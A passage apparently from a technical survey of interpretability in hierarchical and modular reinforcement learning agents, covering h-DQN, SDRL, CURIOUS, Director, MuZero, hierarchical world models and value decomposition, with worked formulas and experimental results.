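In a second test, SDRL drove a simulated taxi. Delivering the passenger earned a reward of 50 in the first task and 5 less in each new task, while collecting a coupon on the map always earned 10. From the eighth task on, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. An earlier planning agent kept delivering the passenger because that was its fixed goal. SDRL switched to the coupon because its planner has no fixed destination and searches only for plans of higher value. However, SDRL learned more slowly in the first task because it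 had to discover that deliveries earned a reward.

### CURIOUS: choosing what to practise

h-DQN and SDRL pursue subgoals in order to score points. CURIOUS has no outside reward, and has to decide which of its abilities to work on. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, trained it to control a simulated robot arm facing two cubes on a table. The designers defined four types of goal: reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a spot, pick a cube up and place it somewhere, and stack one cube on the other. The researchers call these types "modules", but they are kinds of task and not parts of the agent.

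CURIOUS chooses among them by learning progress, meaning how fast its success rate is changing. In about a tenth of episodes, the agent tests itself on a random goal without exploring. Its competence C on a goal type is the share of successes in the last l tests of that type, and its learning progress is the difference from the l tests before:

LP = C(now) − C(l tests ago)

The probability of practising goal type i, out of N types, is then

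p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP(i)| / Σ|LP(j)|

Suppose ε is 0.2. The robot has mastered reaching and cannot yet stack at all, so its progress on both is 0. Its success rate has risen by 0.3 for pushing and by 0.1 for picking and placing. It then chooses pushing 65% of the time, picking and placing 25%, and the other two 5% each. The ε term makes the robot occasionally try every type.

This avoids the noisy TV problem, because an agent makes no progress on something it cannot learn. Colas and colleagues tested this by adding up to seven impossible goal types, which involved pushing cubes that moved randomly out of reach. As the number of impossible types grew, an agent that chose goals at random wasted more time on them, and CURIOUS's advantage over it widened.

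Because the formula uses the absolute value, the robot also returns to skills it is losing. In one run, its success at picking and placing fell after about 80,000 episodes, and it started practising the skill again. Training on other goals had apparently overwritten the skill. The researchers then produced a similar drop by shifting the perceived position of one cube. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for random choice.

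Colas and colleagues also compared ways of organising the agent, this time with goals chosen at random. A single network that handled every goal type, with a code for the current type as part of its input, mastered the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes. A version with a separate expert network for each type took about 450,000, even though the experts shared their experience. Colas and colleagues suggest that a single network can reuse what it learns about reaching when it learns to push. The experts may also have been slower because each trained in only one of every eight rounds, since there were four achievable goal types and four impossible ones. However, skills that share a network can overwrite one another.

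An agent with a flat goal representation learned nothing. Each of its goals combined targets of every type, so it had to put the gripper in one place and a cube in another at the same moment, and it was never rewarded. This failure is a good reason to separate goal types, but the agent is a very weak baseline, because no learning method could have achieved those goals.

### What the current subgoal predicts

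A display of h-DQN's current goal would be easy to read, but it would be a better guide to what the agent is trying to do than to whether it will succeed. Kulkarni and colleagues show a test run in which the meta-controller first picks the key. The controller heads for it, hits the skull and dies. On the next attempt the meta-controller picks the lower right ladder, then the key, then the door, and the controller reaches all three. The display would have correctly shown "key" as a goal on both attempts, although the agent reached the key only on the second.

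Showing a success rate next to the goal would help, and h-DQN already tracks one for each goal to decide how much to explore. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) calculates success rates for individual moves. Its agent steers a spaceship across a 10-by-10 grid in three subtasks: escape some black holes, collect a shield, and reach a wormhole. For every square and direction, the success rate is the number of times the move was part of a successful attempt, divided by the number of times the agent made it. If the agent has moved down from a square 50 times and 40 of those moves belonged to successful attempts, the estimate is 80%. The counts cover all of training, including early mistakes and random exploration, so the estimates can understate how well the trained agent does.

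The goal label is probably faithful in most situations. h-DQN's controller is rewarded only for reaching the current goal, and the goals were random in the first training phase, so a controller that ignored them would have lost reward. This evidence is indirect, because Kulkarni and colleagues report how often the agent reached each goal but not whether the player turns round when someone moves the goal mask from the key to the door.

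Even a faithful label doesn't show when the player will jump or which way round the skull it will go. A network that turns pixels into actions determines both, as in DQN. Similarly, in CURIOUS, "stack" and a target position are clear, but the arm movements come from one large network.

SDRL reveals more because its plan shows the subtasks still to come, but the reasons for the plan are harder to find. One plan is to fetch the key and then go to the door. None of the rules that Lyu and colleagues print for this room specifies that the door needs a key, and one of the 13 subtasks is going to the door without it. The agent learned that subtask and then dropped it because it didn't contribute to the best plan. The reason for fetching the key first is therefore in the learned values, though a person who sees the plan might assume that the planner has a rule about the locked door. Lyu and colleagues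 treat interpretability as "a qualitative metric" and support it with graphs of each subtask's progress, but they didn't test whether people understood the agent better.

CURIOUS's practice probabilities explain its training rather than its movements, much like the bandit in Agent57. A high probability can mean that the robot is improving quickly at a skill or forgetting it, and only the success rate shows which. Colas and colleagues add that their estimate lags, so the robot may keep practising a skill it has already mastered.

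### When the vocabulary is wrong or incomplete

Designers can only name what they know about. In *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) studied what happens when designers miss something. One of their tasks is a modified Montezuma room. The door needs two keys, one of them hidden, the ladder breaks after one use, and a tube leads only down. The player therefore has to go down the tube, collect both keys and return by the ladder. An expert who knew only the original game would write rules with one key, a reliable ladder and no tube.

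An agent that followed plans made from those rules satisfied the subgoals as written but failed, because it always went down the ladder and then couldn't get back up. An agent that learned one skill for each subgoal also satisfied them and failed. It took the ladder because that was the shortest way down, and it never made the extra effort to find the hidden key.

Guan and colleagues' agent learns several skills for each subgoal. A skill earns slightly less reward if it ends in states that the other skills also reach, so the skills learn to end in different states. For example, one goes down by the ladder and another by the tube, and some collect one key while others collect both. A higher level then learns which combination of skills opens the door. This agent had a high success rate in all three test environments, and every alternative failed.

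Guan and colleagues list SDRL among the methods that need a correct model, while Lyu and colleagues say its rules can be coarse and inaccurate. Both are partly right. If the rules suggest a subtask that can't be achieved, SDRL drops it. But SDRL has no obvious way to handle rules that miss a distinction, such as that between one key and two, because it learns a single policy per subtask, which will tend to learn the easiest version. Guan and colleagues didn't test SDRL itself, only an agent modelled on its predecessor and a similar system.

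Their solution improves performance but makes the agent somewhat harder to interpret. In another of their tasks, a household robot has to recharge before it opens a door, but the designer's rules don't cover batteries. The agent learns two skills that both count as "open the door", and only the one that visits the charger first works. A person who sees only "open the door" cannot tell the two skills apart, so the label is least informative where the designer's knowledge is incomplete.

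It would help if the system could at least detect when its vocabulary lacks a needed concept. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) does this for explanations of why a suggested plan would fail. Suppose a user asks why the player in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't walk left, where there is a skull. The method lists the user's concepts that are false at that point, such as "no skull on the left" and "on a ladder". It then samples other states in which walking left works, and deletes any concept that is false in one of them. "On a ladder" is soon deleted, because the player can often walk left without being on one. "No skull on the left" remains and becomes the explanation. If no concepts remain, the method reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

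They tested these explanations on people, using a variant of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the player has to turn on a switch before pushing. When players made an invalid move, one group saw the missing condition in words, and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The group given words finished in 44 seconds on average, and the group given saliency maps in 134. The difference is large, though the sample was small, with 48 graduate students after exclusions. However, the words explained a rule of the game. Knowing that rule helps someone play but may not help them predict which of several valid moves an agent will choose.

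### Discovering subgoals and specifying them in words

Researchers have long tried to make agents find their own subgoals. One difficulty is what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls option collapse. An agent that learns its options end to end often ends up with several that behave almost identically, so naming them would be pointless.

In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) derive subgoals from sudden increases in novelty. Their agent explores Montezuma's Revenge and estimates how novel each screen is. When novelty jumps, it compares that screen with less novel ones from shortly before or after. An image-segmentation model divides the screen into parts, and an attribution method estimates how much each part contributed to the jump. The new subgoal is to make the parts that contributed look the same again, whatever the rest of the screen shows.

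Ignoring the rest of the image was essential. The researchers gave two agents the same set of novel screens to match, but required one to match only the selected parts and the other to match the whole image. The first finished with about 1,100 points and the second with 0, probably because an exact match, including the score and enemy positions, is so rare that the agent has little to learn from. The first agent's score is well above the 400 points available in the first room but far below a human's.

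These subgoals are partly readable. Boxes on the screen show exactly what each one checks, and the same check decides when the option has succeeded, so the boxes describe the subgoal faithfully. But a person still has to work out what each of the around 200 subgoals means. One is met whenever the player is in a certain region of the screen, in any room. Another requires picking up a key with exactly one life left, which a designer would be unlikely to think of. Some are useless as goals because they track moving enemies that the agent cannot control.

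Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, keep the designers' list of subtasks and let people describe in plain language how the agent should carry them out. A language model turns the description into two pieces of reward code, one that scores the choice of subtask, given the previous subtask and the current state, and one that scores each action, given the current subtask. In a simulated kitchen, for example, a robot has to move apples and eggs to the sink, alternating between the two, and keep away from a stool whenever it is fetching or delivering an egg.

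An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action, so it can't express "alternate" unless the state records what the robot delivered last. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single reward of this kind, it often used variables that didn't exist. Among the agents that completed the kitchen task, 87.5% of those with two-level rewards alternated perfectly, and none of those with a single reward did. Newer models would presumably write better code, but that wouldn't add the last delivery to the state.

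The advantage was also large in a salad-making task where the state contained all the necessary information. Agents had to chop the ingredients in a given order, and 93% of the two-level agents did so perfectly, compared with 10% of the others. Writing a reward in terms of "chop onion" is much simpler than writing one that detects chopping from coordinates.

Thirty people then watched videos from two of the three tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the agents followed the instructions. For the chopping order, the two-level agents averaged 4.47 and the others 1.70. In a rescue task, both kinds of agent got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, an instruction that a single reward can express. The participants rated behaviour they had already seen, so the ratings don't show whether named subtasks help people predict what an agent will do next.

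## Director and MuZero: agents that plan with a learned world model

h-DQN, SDRL and CURIOUS choose among subgoals that their designers named. Director, an agent from 2022, has to find its own. It learns a world model from camera images, picks subgoals in the model's internal representation, and can turn each one into a picture. MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019, also plans with a learned model. But DeepMind trained that model to predict rewards and good moves instead of images, so its internal states don't have to resemble the game.

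### How Director's parts fit together

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee et al., 2022) introduces Director, which consists of a world model, a goal compressor, a manager that picks goals and a worker that pursues them. All four train at the same time.

The world model uses a list of 1,024 numbers, called the state, to summarise what the agent has seen so far. One network computes the state from the previous state, the last action and the new image. A second predicts the next state without seeing the image, a third reconstructs the image from the state, and a fourth predicts the reward. Training reduces the errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward, and the gap between the state predicted without the image and the state computed with it. The agent can simulate a course of action by running the second network repeatedly, without reconstructing any images.

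A goal is a state for the worker to reach. Choosing all 1,024 numbers of a state at once would be very hard for the manager, so the goal compressor learns to turn a state into a short code and back. The code has eight parts with eight possible values each, which allows about 16.8 million codes. The manager picks a new code every eight steps, and the compressor expands it into a full goal g.

If the worker's action leads to state s′, its reward is

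r = (g · s′) / m²

Here g · s′ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and m is the length of the longer vector. Suppose states had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 4), which has length 5. Reaching (3, 4) would earn 25/25 = 1, and reaching (4, 3) would earn 24/25 = 0.96. Reaching (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the goal but is twice as long, would earn only 50/100 = 0.5.

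The manager's reward combines the task reward with a novelty bonus, which is the compressor's error when it encodes and reconstructs the new state. The compressor trains on the agent's past experience, so it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. Like Agent57, the manager keeps separate value estimates for the two rewards. It rescales both, then gives the task a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of 0.1.

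The manager and worker learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps, in which the manager makes two choices. Value estimates account for the rewards after that. This is background planning, as in Dyna. Director doesn't simulate anything when it acts, so a person can inspect its current goal but won't find a plan beyond it.

### One decision in a maze

In the Ant Maze tasks, Director controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. It sees through a camera on the robot and receives a reward only while touching an object somewhere in the maze. The walls have different colours to help it work out where it is. A decision goes like this:

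1. The world model combines the new camera image with the previous state and action to compute the current state.
2. If eight steps have passed since the last choice, the manager picks a new code. Early in the episode, it picks one that stands for a view of a purple wall in the middle of the maze.
3. The goal compressor expands the code into a list of 1,024 numbers.
4. The worker receives the current state and the goal, and sets the forces on the robot's joints. It keeps the same goal for eight steps, or 0.16 seconds. The wall is much further away than that, but the manager may choose distant goals and can choose a similar one next time.
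5. The agent stores the image, action and reward. Every 16 steps, it updates the world model and goal compressor on stored sequences. It then imagines new sequences, scores them for task reward, novelty and closeness to the goal, and updates the manager and worker.

After the robot reaches the purple wall, the manager targets the reward object and then a brown wall behind it, which makes the robot step onto the object.

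### Results and ablations

Hafner and colleagues compared Director with DreamerV2, which learns in the same kind of world model but has no hierarchy, and with Plan2Explore, which adds an exploration bonus to a non-hierarchical agent. They used four increasingly difficult mazes, in which a robot had to reach an object, and ran each agent five times. DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest maze. Plan2Explore made some early progress there, but it moved so chaotically that the robot often flipped over. Director learned to reach the object reliably in all four mazes.

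In a second set of tasks, called Pin Pad, the agent moves a square over coloured pads and earns 10 points for stepping on all of them in the right order, but nothing for a partial sequence. Plan2Explore did well with three pads, earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed completely with six, while Director found the sequence every time.

The ablations, which Hafner and colleagues report as learning curves, show which parts of the design mattered.

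| Change to Director | Effect |
|---|---|
| Manager picks all 1,024 numbers directly | Works surprisingly well on some tasks, but fails where rewards are sparser |
| Worker's reward is based on straight-line distance to the goal | Much worse |
| No novelty bonus for the manager | Fails in the Ant Maze, but makes little difference on standard tasks |
| Novelty bonus for the worker as well | Worse in the Ant Maze, because leg movements become chaotic |
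| Task reward for the worker as well | Closes the gap to DreamerV2 on standard tasks |

With the last change, Director's median score on 55 Atari games was higher than DreamerV2's.

### Hierarchy or exploration?

Director's results don't show why its hierarchy helped. Nachum, Tang and colleagues had investigated this question with earlier agents in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). They used four tasks in which a simulated ant walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Ordinary, non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress. The researchers mainly studied HIRO, an agent whose higher level sets a target position every ten steps.

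Hierarchy might make learning easier, because the higher level has fewer decisions to evaluate and positions are more closely related to success than joint forces are. It might also improve exploration, since a robot that heads for random positions covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a non-hierarchical "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It took 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided it learned from several real rewards at a time, as Rainbow does. If hierarchy made learning much easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind even with good data.

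Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. One method, Explore & Exploit, alternates between a policy that seeks reward and a policy that heads for random positions. Another, Switching Ensemble, trains five reward-seeking policies and switches between them every few steps. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration.

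HIRO and both alternatives did worse when their policies shared one network, but CURIOUS learned faster with a shared network, perhaps because reaching and pushing have more in common than pursuing a position and maximising task reward.

In ablations, Director failed in the Ant Maze without the manager's novelty bonus, which fits Nachum and colleagues' conclusion. The comparison with Plan2Explore doesn't rule out that conclusion, because Plan2Explore explores one step at a time, while Nachum and colleagues found that exploration usually worked much better when the agent stuck with one behaviour for several steps. DreamerV2 with Explore & Exploit would be a more informative baseline. If that agent solved the large mazes, Director's hierarchy would seem to be mainly a way of exploring.

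Still, the 2019 result doesn't transfer directly to Director. HIRO had no world model, and the researchers gave it positions as goals because positions suit these tasks. Director has to learn from images which goals are useful. Nachum and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested.

The result also matters for transparency. If hierarchy mainly helps an agent collect experience, a developer could train with a hierarchy and then deploy the shadow agent, which performs about as well but has no subgoals to inspect.

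### What the pictures of goals show

Hafner and colleagues call Director's decisions interpretable because the world model can decode its goals into images. Many of these images are easy to read. In Crafter, a survival game, they show more wood and stone in the inventory and, at nightfall, a small cave or island where the player can hide from monsters.

There is also some reason to think the goals control the worker. In the standard version, the worker is rewarded only for approaching its goal. Since Director still solves the tasks, information about what to do must reach the worker through the goals. This argument is weaker for the version that also gives the worker task reward, because that worker could sometimes ignore the goal and still do well. That version scores higher, so here the better-performing version is somewhat less transparent.

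Even if the goal vector controls the worker, the picture decoded from it can be misleading. In a 3D task about collecting good objects, the decoded goals include wall textures, but the worker collects the objects whatever the walls look like. Hafner and colleagues see this as a strength, because the worker concentrates on what it can achieve. But a viewer can't tell from the picture which parts are irrelevant. The picture can also leave out something important. When Director controls a walking robot, the goal looks like a forward-leaning pose, but the vector probably also specifies a high speed, which a still image can't show.

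The picture is harder to interpret in the humanoid walking task. It shows a body stretched out with open arms, and the worker responds with energetic forward jumps. Hafner and colleagues note that the manager has no information that its choices correspond to states. It learns only which codes lead to reward, so it may favour the stretched pose because trying to reach it happens to propel the robot forward. In that case, the picture correctly shows what the worker is rewarded for, but it doesn't show the manager's aim.

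Other pictures are correct but not very informative. In Pong, the manager's goal picture shows a higher score. The worker achieves this by outplaying the opponent, but the picture doesn't help predict where the paddle will go.

The evidence for interpretability consists of example episodes. A proper test would replace the purple-wall goal with another partway through an episode and check whether the robot turns. Changing only the wall texture would show whether that part of the goal matters. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the images to audit failures or intervene, but they didn't report such tests or ask people to predict the agent's behaviour.

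### MuZero: a model without pictures

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, whose model has three functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and gives a probability for each action.

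To train the model, MuZero takes a stored sequence of play, computes the hidden state at the start, and runs the second function for five steps with the actions it really took. The loss adds up three kinds of error:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The correct rewards and values come from what happened in the game and from later searches, and the correct policy is the one MuZero's search produced at the time. Another term in the loss keeps the network's weights small. Unlike Director's loss, MuZero's does not penalize the model for failing to reconstruct the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the agent can make up its own version of the game's rules, whichever makes its planning most accurate.

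MuZero also differs from Director in planning before it acts. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. At each point in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found for the action so far, and P is the probability that the policy gives it. N is the number of simulations that have tried any action from this point, n is the number that have tried this action, and c is about 1.25. Suppose 12 of 16 simulations tried move A, which has a Q of 0.5 and a P of 0.8. The other four tried move B, which has a Q of 0.6 and a P of 0.2. A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.80, so the search tries A again even though B has the higher average value. After the search, MuZero favours the action that was tried most often.

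MuZero matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although only AlphaZero was given the rules. On Atari, a version designed to need less data reached a median of 731% of the human score after 200 million frames, compared with 231% for Rainbow. Search helped much more in Go than on Atari, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation per move, when it chose actions using its policy alone.

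### Where MuZero's predictions fail

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model predicts rewards correctly. They trained 80 agents on the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's predictions with the true outcomes. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even when the agent followed its usual behaviour.

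For sampled states, the researchers evaluated every possible sequence of four or eight actions and found that the less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its result. This limits what the agent can discover by planning, because it can't tell that an unfamiliar strategy is better if the model predicts the results wrongly.

He and colleagues then removed the policy's influence on the search by setting P to the same value for every action. To test the model by itself, they also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It did much better when they restored the policy's probabilities. The policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search in regions where the model is reliable. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a more powerful way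 to represent values and policies. But their test was harsher than normal play, and the complete MuZero agents did substantially better with search than without it.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make MuZero's hidden states visible by training it with an added decoder that turns each one back into an observation. In Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in recent training, and stayed accurate for a few simulated moves. On Atari, small moving objects became blurry or disappeared, and the ball in Breakout was missing even before any simulation. The agent still averaged 359 points in Breakout, which would be hard without tracking the ball. So the hidden state probably contains the ball's position and the decoder fails to recover it, perhaps because such a small object adds little to the reconstruction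 error.

Adding a decoder also changes the model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to reconstruct observations leaves its performance about the same but makes the model more accurate. The decoder's pictures may therefore show more of the game than an ordinary MuZero represents.

Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree from Gomoku. Some branches contained impossible moves, such as a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game had ended. In one such continuation, White completed five in a row after Black had won, but the model's value still correctly favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

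MuZero can play well despite such errors because the search averages many values, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. With thousands of simulations per move, however, performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, though it kept improving in Go and Gomoku.

In one respect, a decoded search tree would be a more faithful explanation than a picture of a goal, because the search directly determines the move. But the tree is large, and the impossible positions in it also affect the averages, so removing them to make the tree easier to read would also remove part of the reason for the move.

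### Planning on several timescales

Director's world model predicts one step at a time. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) presents the kind of agent that Eppe and colleagues had found missing, with a world model on each level and policies trained in simulation. The agent made decisions on two levels but did not achieve higher final returns than traditional methods. The main problem the researchers identified was that policies exploited errors in the higher-level model, learning actions that worked in the simulation but not in the actual environment.

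More recent systems have had better results by planning just before they act. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, which learns from recorded robot movements without rewards. One model predicts the result of a short step, and another predicts the result of a long step, which is a sequence of actions summarised in a few numbers. Given a picture of the desired result, HWM searches for a series of long steps that leads to it. The predicted state after the first long step becomes the subgoal for the short-step planner. The system then acts, takes a new observation and replans.

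The table compares HWM with planners that use only the short-step model.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push a T-shaped block to a goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Navigate unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

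Picking up a cup is difficult for the one-level planner because the arm first has to move away from its final position, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. When researchers supplied a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal, the same planner succeeded 80% of the time with both objects. This suggests that its model could predict the necessary movements but the planner lacked a suitable subgoal. The test is also the kind of intervention missing from the Director paper. The robot behaved differently when the subgoal changed and the planner stayed the same, so these subgoals do guide its behaviour.

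When the summary of a long action contained more than four numbers, HWM tended to propose subgoals that lay on a valid route but were too hard for the short-step planner to reach. A person looking at a picture of such a subgoal would see a reasonable plan and might not expect the robot to fail.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own representation, whereas HWM's levels share one. In a maze with a simulated ant, adding two levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, nearly twice that of a three-level version of HWM. In two of the other three environments, the two systems performed similarly.

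The separate representations also make the subgoals easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover facts about the ant from each level's states. The ant's position was easy to recover at every level, but its pose became harder to recover at higher levels. Pictures decoded from those levels also show the ant in the right place but with blurred legs. Unlike Director's wall textures, the blurred legs suggest that the plan leaves this detail open. The probe results support that reading, whereas there was no such support for interpreting the missing ball in MuZero's decoded screens. However, the higher levels filtered out hardly any detail in the two simulated manipulation tasks, where fast and slow changes were less distinct.

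Both systems learn from recorded data, so better exploration during training can't explain why their hierarchies help. This shows that hierarchy can have benefits beyond exploration. It doesn't contradict Nachum and colleagues, whose agents didn't plan with a model.

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentOWL, another agent that explores for itself. AgentOWL receives a list of goals, such as touching particular objects in Montezuma's Revenge, and learns an option for each. Its world model predicts which goals will be met after an option ends. A language model writes the world model as short programs, and AgentOWL learns how much weight to give each one. The language model also suggests which goals would be useful steps towards a harder one.

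AgentOWL addresses the timing problem that Eppe and colleagues described, in which higher levels learn from lower-level skills that are still changing. When training an option, it discards episodes that used unreliable, barely trained options. In three difficult Atari games and a block-stacking task, AgentOWL eventually mastered more options than any comparison agent, including a hierarchical agent without the world model. An option counted as mastered if it succeeded in at least half of recent attempts.

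It could also recombine its skills. From a new starting point in Private Eye, it reached three familiar goals in 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. After it learned one more option, which led back to the usual starting point, it reached all three every time without further training. In a block-stacking test with an arrangement it had never seen, it succeeded in all 100 attempts, while an ordinary deep Q-learning agent succeeded in 73%.

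These results depend on more help than Director receives. AgentOWL gets a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images, and designers supply the goals, normally in order of difficulty. In return, its world model consists of programs about named goals, which are much easier to read than 1,024 numbers. But AgentOWL uses the world model mainly to guide exploration while it learns an option, and gradually hands control to a neural policy trained in the real environment. After training, the programs may still correctly predict what an option will achieve, but the neural policy chooses the next action or option.

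## One value function per reward: combining modules that want different things

Hierarchical agents such as h-DQN and Director divide decisions between levels. A designer can also divide an agent by reward, as in Agent57, which separates the game score from curiosity. Each module then learns the value of every action for one kind of reward, such as food or safety, and the agent combines these values to choose a single action.

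Dividing the reward can make each learning problem much smaller. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a 5-by-5 grid where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 squares, which makes 25³ = 15,625 states. A module that only finds food can ignore the wolf, and one that only avoids the wolf can ignore the food, so each has just 25² = 625 states to learn. Combining the modules is the difficult part, because the rabbit can make only one move at a time and the wolf may be standing in front of the food.

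### Why the values add up

Suppose that the reward r at every step is the sum of several types, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Written out in full, the Q-value of an action under a fixed policy is

Q(s, a) = E[ r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + … ]

Each reward in this formula is a sum of types, so the terms can be regrouped by type. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which gives

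Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where Q₁ counts only rewards of the first type, and so on. For example, suppose the rabbit's policy leads it to food on the third step, for a reward of 1, and to the wolf on the fourth, for a reward of −1. With a discount of 0.9, the food value is 0.81, the wolf value is −0.729, and the Q-value is 0.081.

This is exact, but only if every type has the same discount and every component describes the same policy. The obvious way to train the modules, running Q-learning on each one's own reward, can break the second condition because each module takes its own maximum over the next actions. The food module learns what the rabbit would get by heading straight for the food from the next step on, and the wolf module learns what the rabbit would get by running away, but the rabbit can't do both. The sum of the modules' maxima is at least as large as the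 maximum of their sum, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for all of them.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call this kind of learning egocentric in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. They show that, worse than inflating the values, it can stop the agent from ever reaching a goal.

### An agent that never moves

Their example has three goals around a central square. Suppose each goal is at the end of its own corridor, two steps from the centre, and gives a reward of 1 only once. Each goal has one module, and the discount factor is 0.9.

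If the agent steps towards the first goal, it can collect the reward on the next step, so the first module assigns the move a value of 0.9. The other two goals are now three steps away instead of two, so their modules each assign the move a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent stands still, every goal is still two steps away, so each module assigns standing still a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

| Action in the central square | First goal | Second goal | Third goal | Sum |
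|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Step towards the first goal | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.358 |

Standing still has the higher total. On the next turn nothing has changed, so the agent stands still again and never collects anything. Each module's value is correct for an agent that will pursue only that module's goal. The total is wrong because the agent would have to go in three directions at once to achieve it.

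The problem isn't specific to a discount of 0.9. Standing still wins whenever

3γ² > γ + 2γ³

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives 2γ² − 3γ + 1 < 0, or (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0, which is true for every γ between 0.5 and 1.

Laroche and colleagues point out that randomness doesn't help this agent. Suppose a random move takes it one step into a corridor, right next to a goal. Taking the goal has a summed value of 1 + 2 × 0.9⁴ = 2.312, while going back to the centre has a value of 2.43, so the agent turns round. Its problem is therefore different from that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between food and water. The donkey's options are equally good, so a coin flip would save it.

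A low discount factor, γ, avoids the trap. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent cannot get stuck if the outcomes of its moves are certain, it can undo every move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3. At that value, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.00005 of its immediate value, so the agent hardly plans ahead at all.

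### Learning the value of what the agent will really do

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had proposed a better solution, Q-decomposition, in 2003. Each module still has its own reward, but it learns with an algorithm called Sarsa instead of Q-learning:

Qⱼ(s, a) ← Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − Qⱼ(s, a) ]

Here j is the module's number. The only change is that the value of a′, the next action the whole agent takes, replaces the maximum. Because a′ is the same for every module, all the modules learn about the same policy, and their values add up again. If every module observes the full state, the sum of their updates is exactly the Sarsa update for the total reward, so the agent can reach the best joint policy as it stops exploring.

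In the corridor example, an agent following the best policy collects one goal on the second step, another on the sixth and the last on the tenth. The three modules' values for the first move are 0.9, 0.9⁵ and 0.9⁹, which add up to 1.878. Waiting a turn first multiplies each value by 0.9 and lowers the total to 1.690, so the agent moves immediately.

This makes the modules less independent. The food module's values now depend on how often the wolf module makes the rabbit turn back, so replacing one module leaves the others' values out of date. Smaller state spaces also cause difficulties, because a food module that ignores the wolf can't tell when the rabbit is about to flee. It can only learn an average over the times when the rabbit flees and the times when it doesn't. Laroche and colleagues note that convergence is no longer guaranteed in such cases.

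Sarsa's value estimates also reflect the agent's exploratory mistakes. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained a decomposed Sarsa agent on a strategy game to show people its separate values. The trained agent never seemed to attack its own side if it had an alternative. Yet even when attacking an enemy, it often predicted large losses from damage to friendly units. The researchers traced these predictions to training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random.

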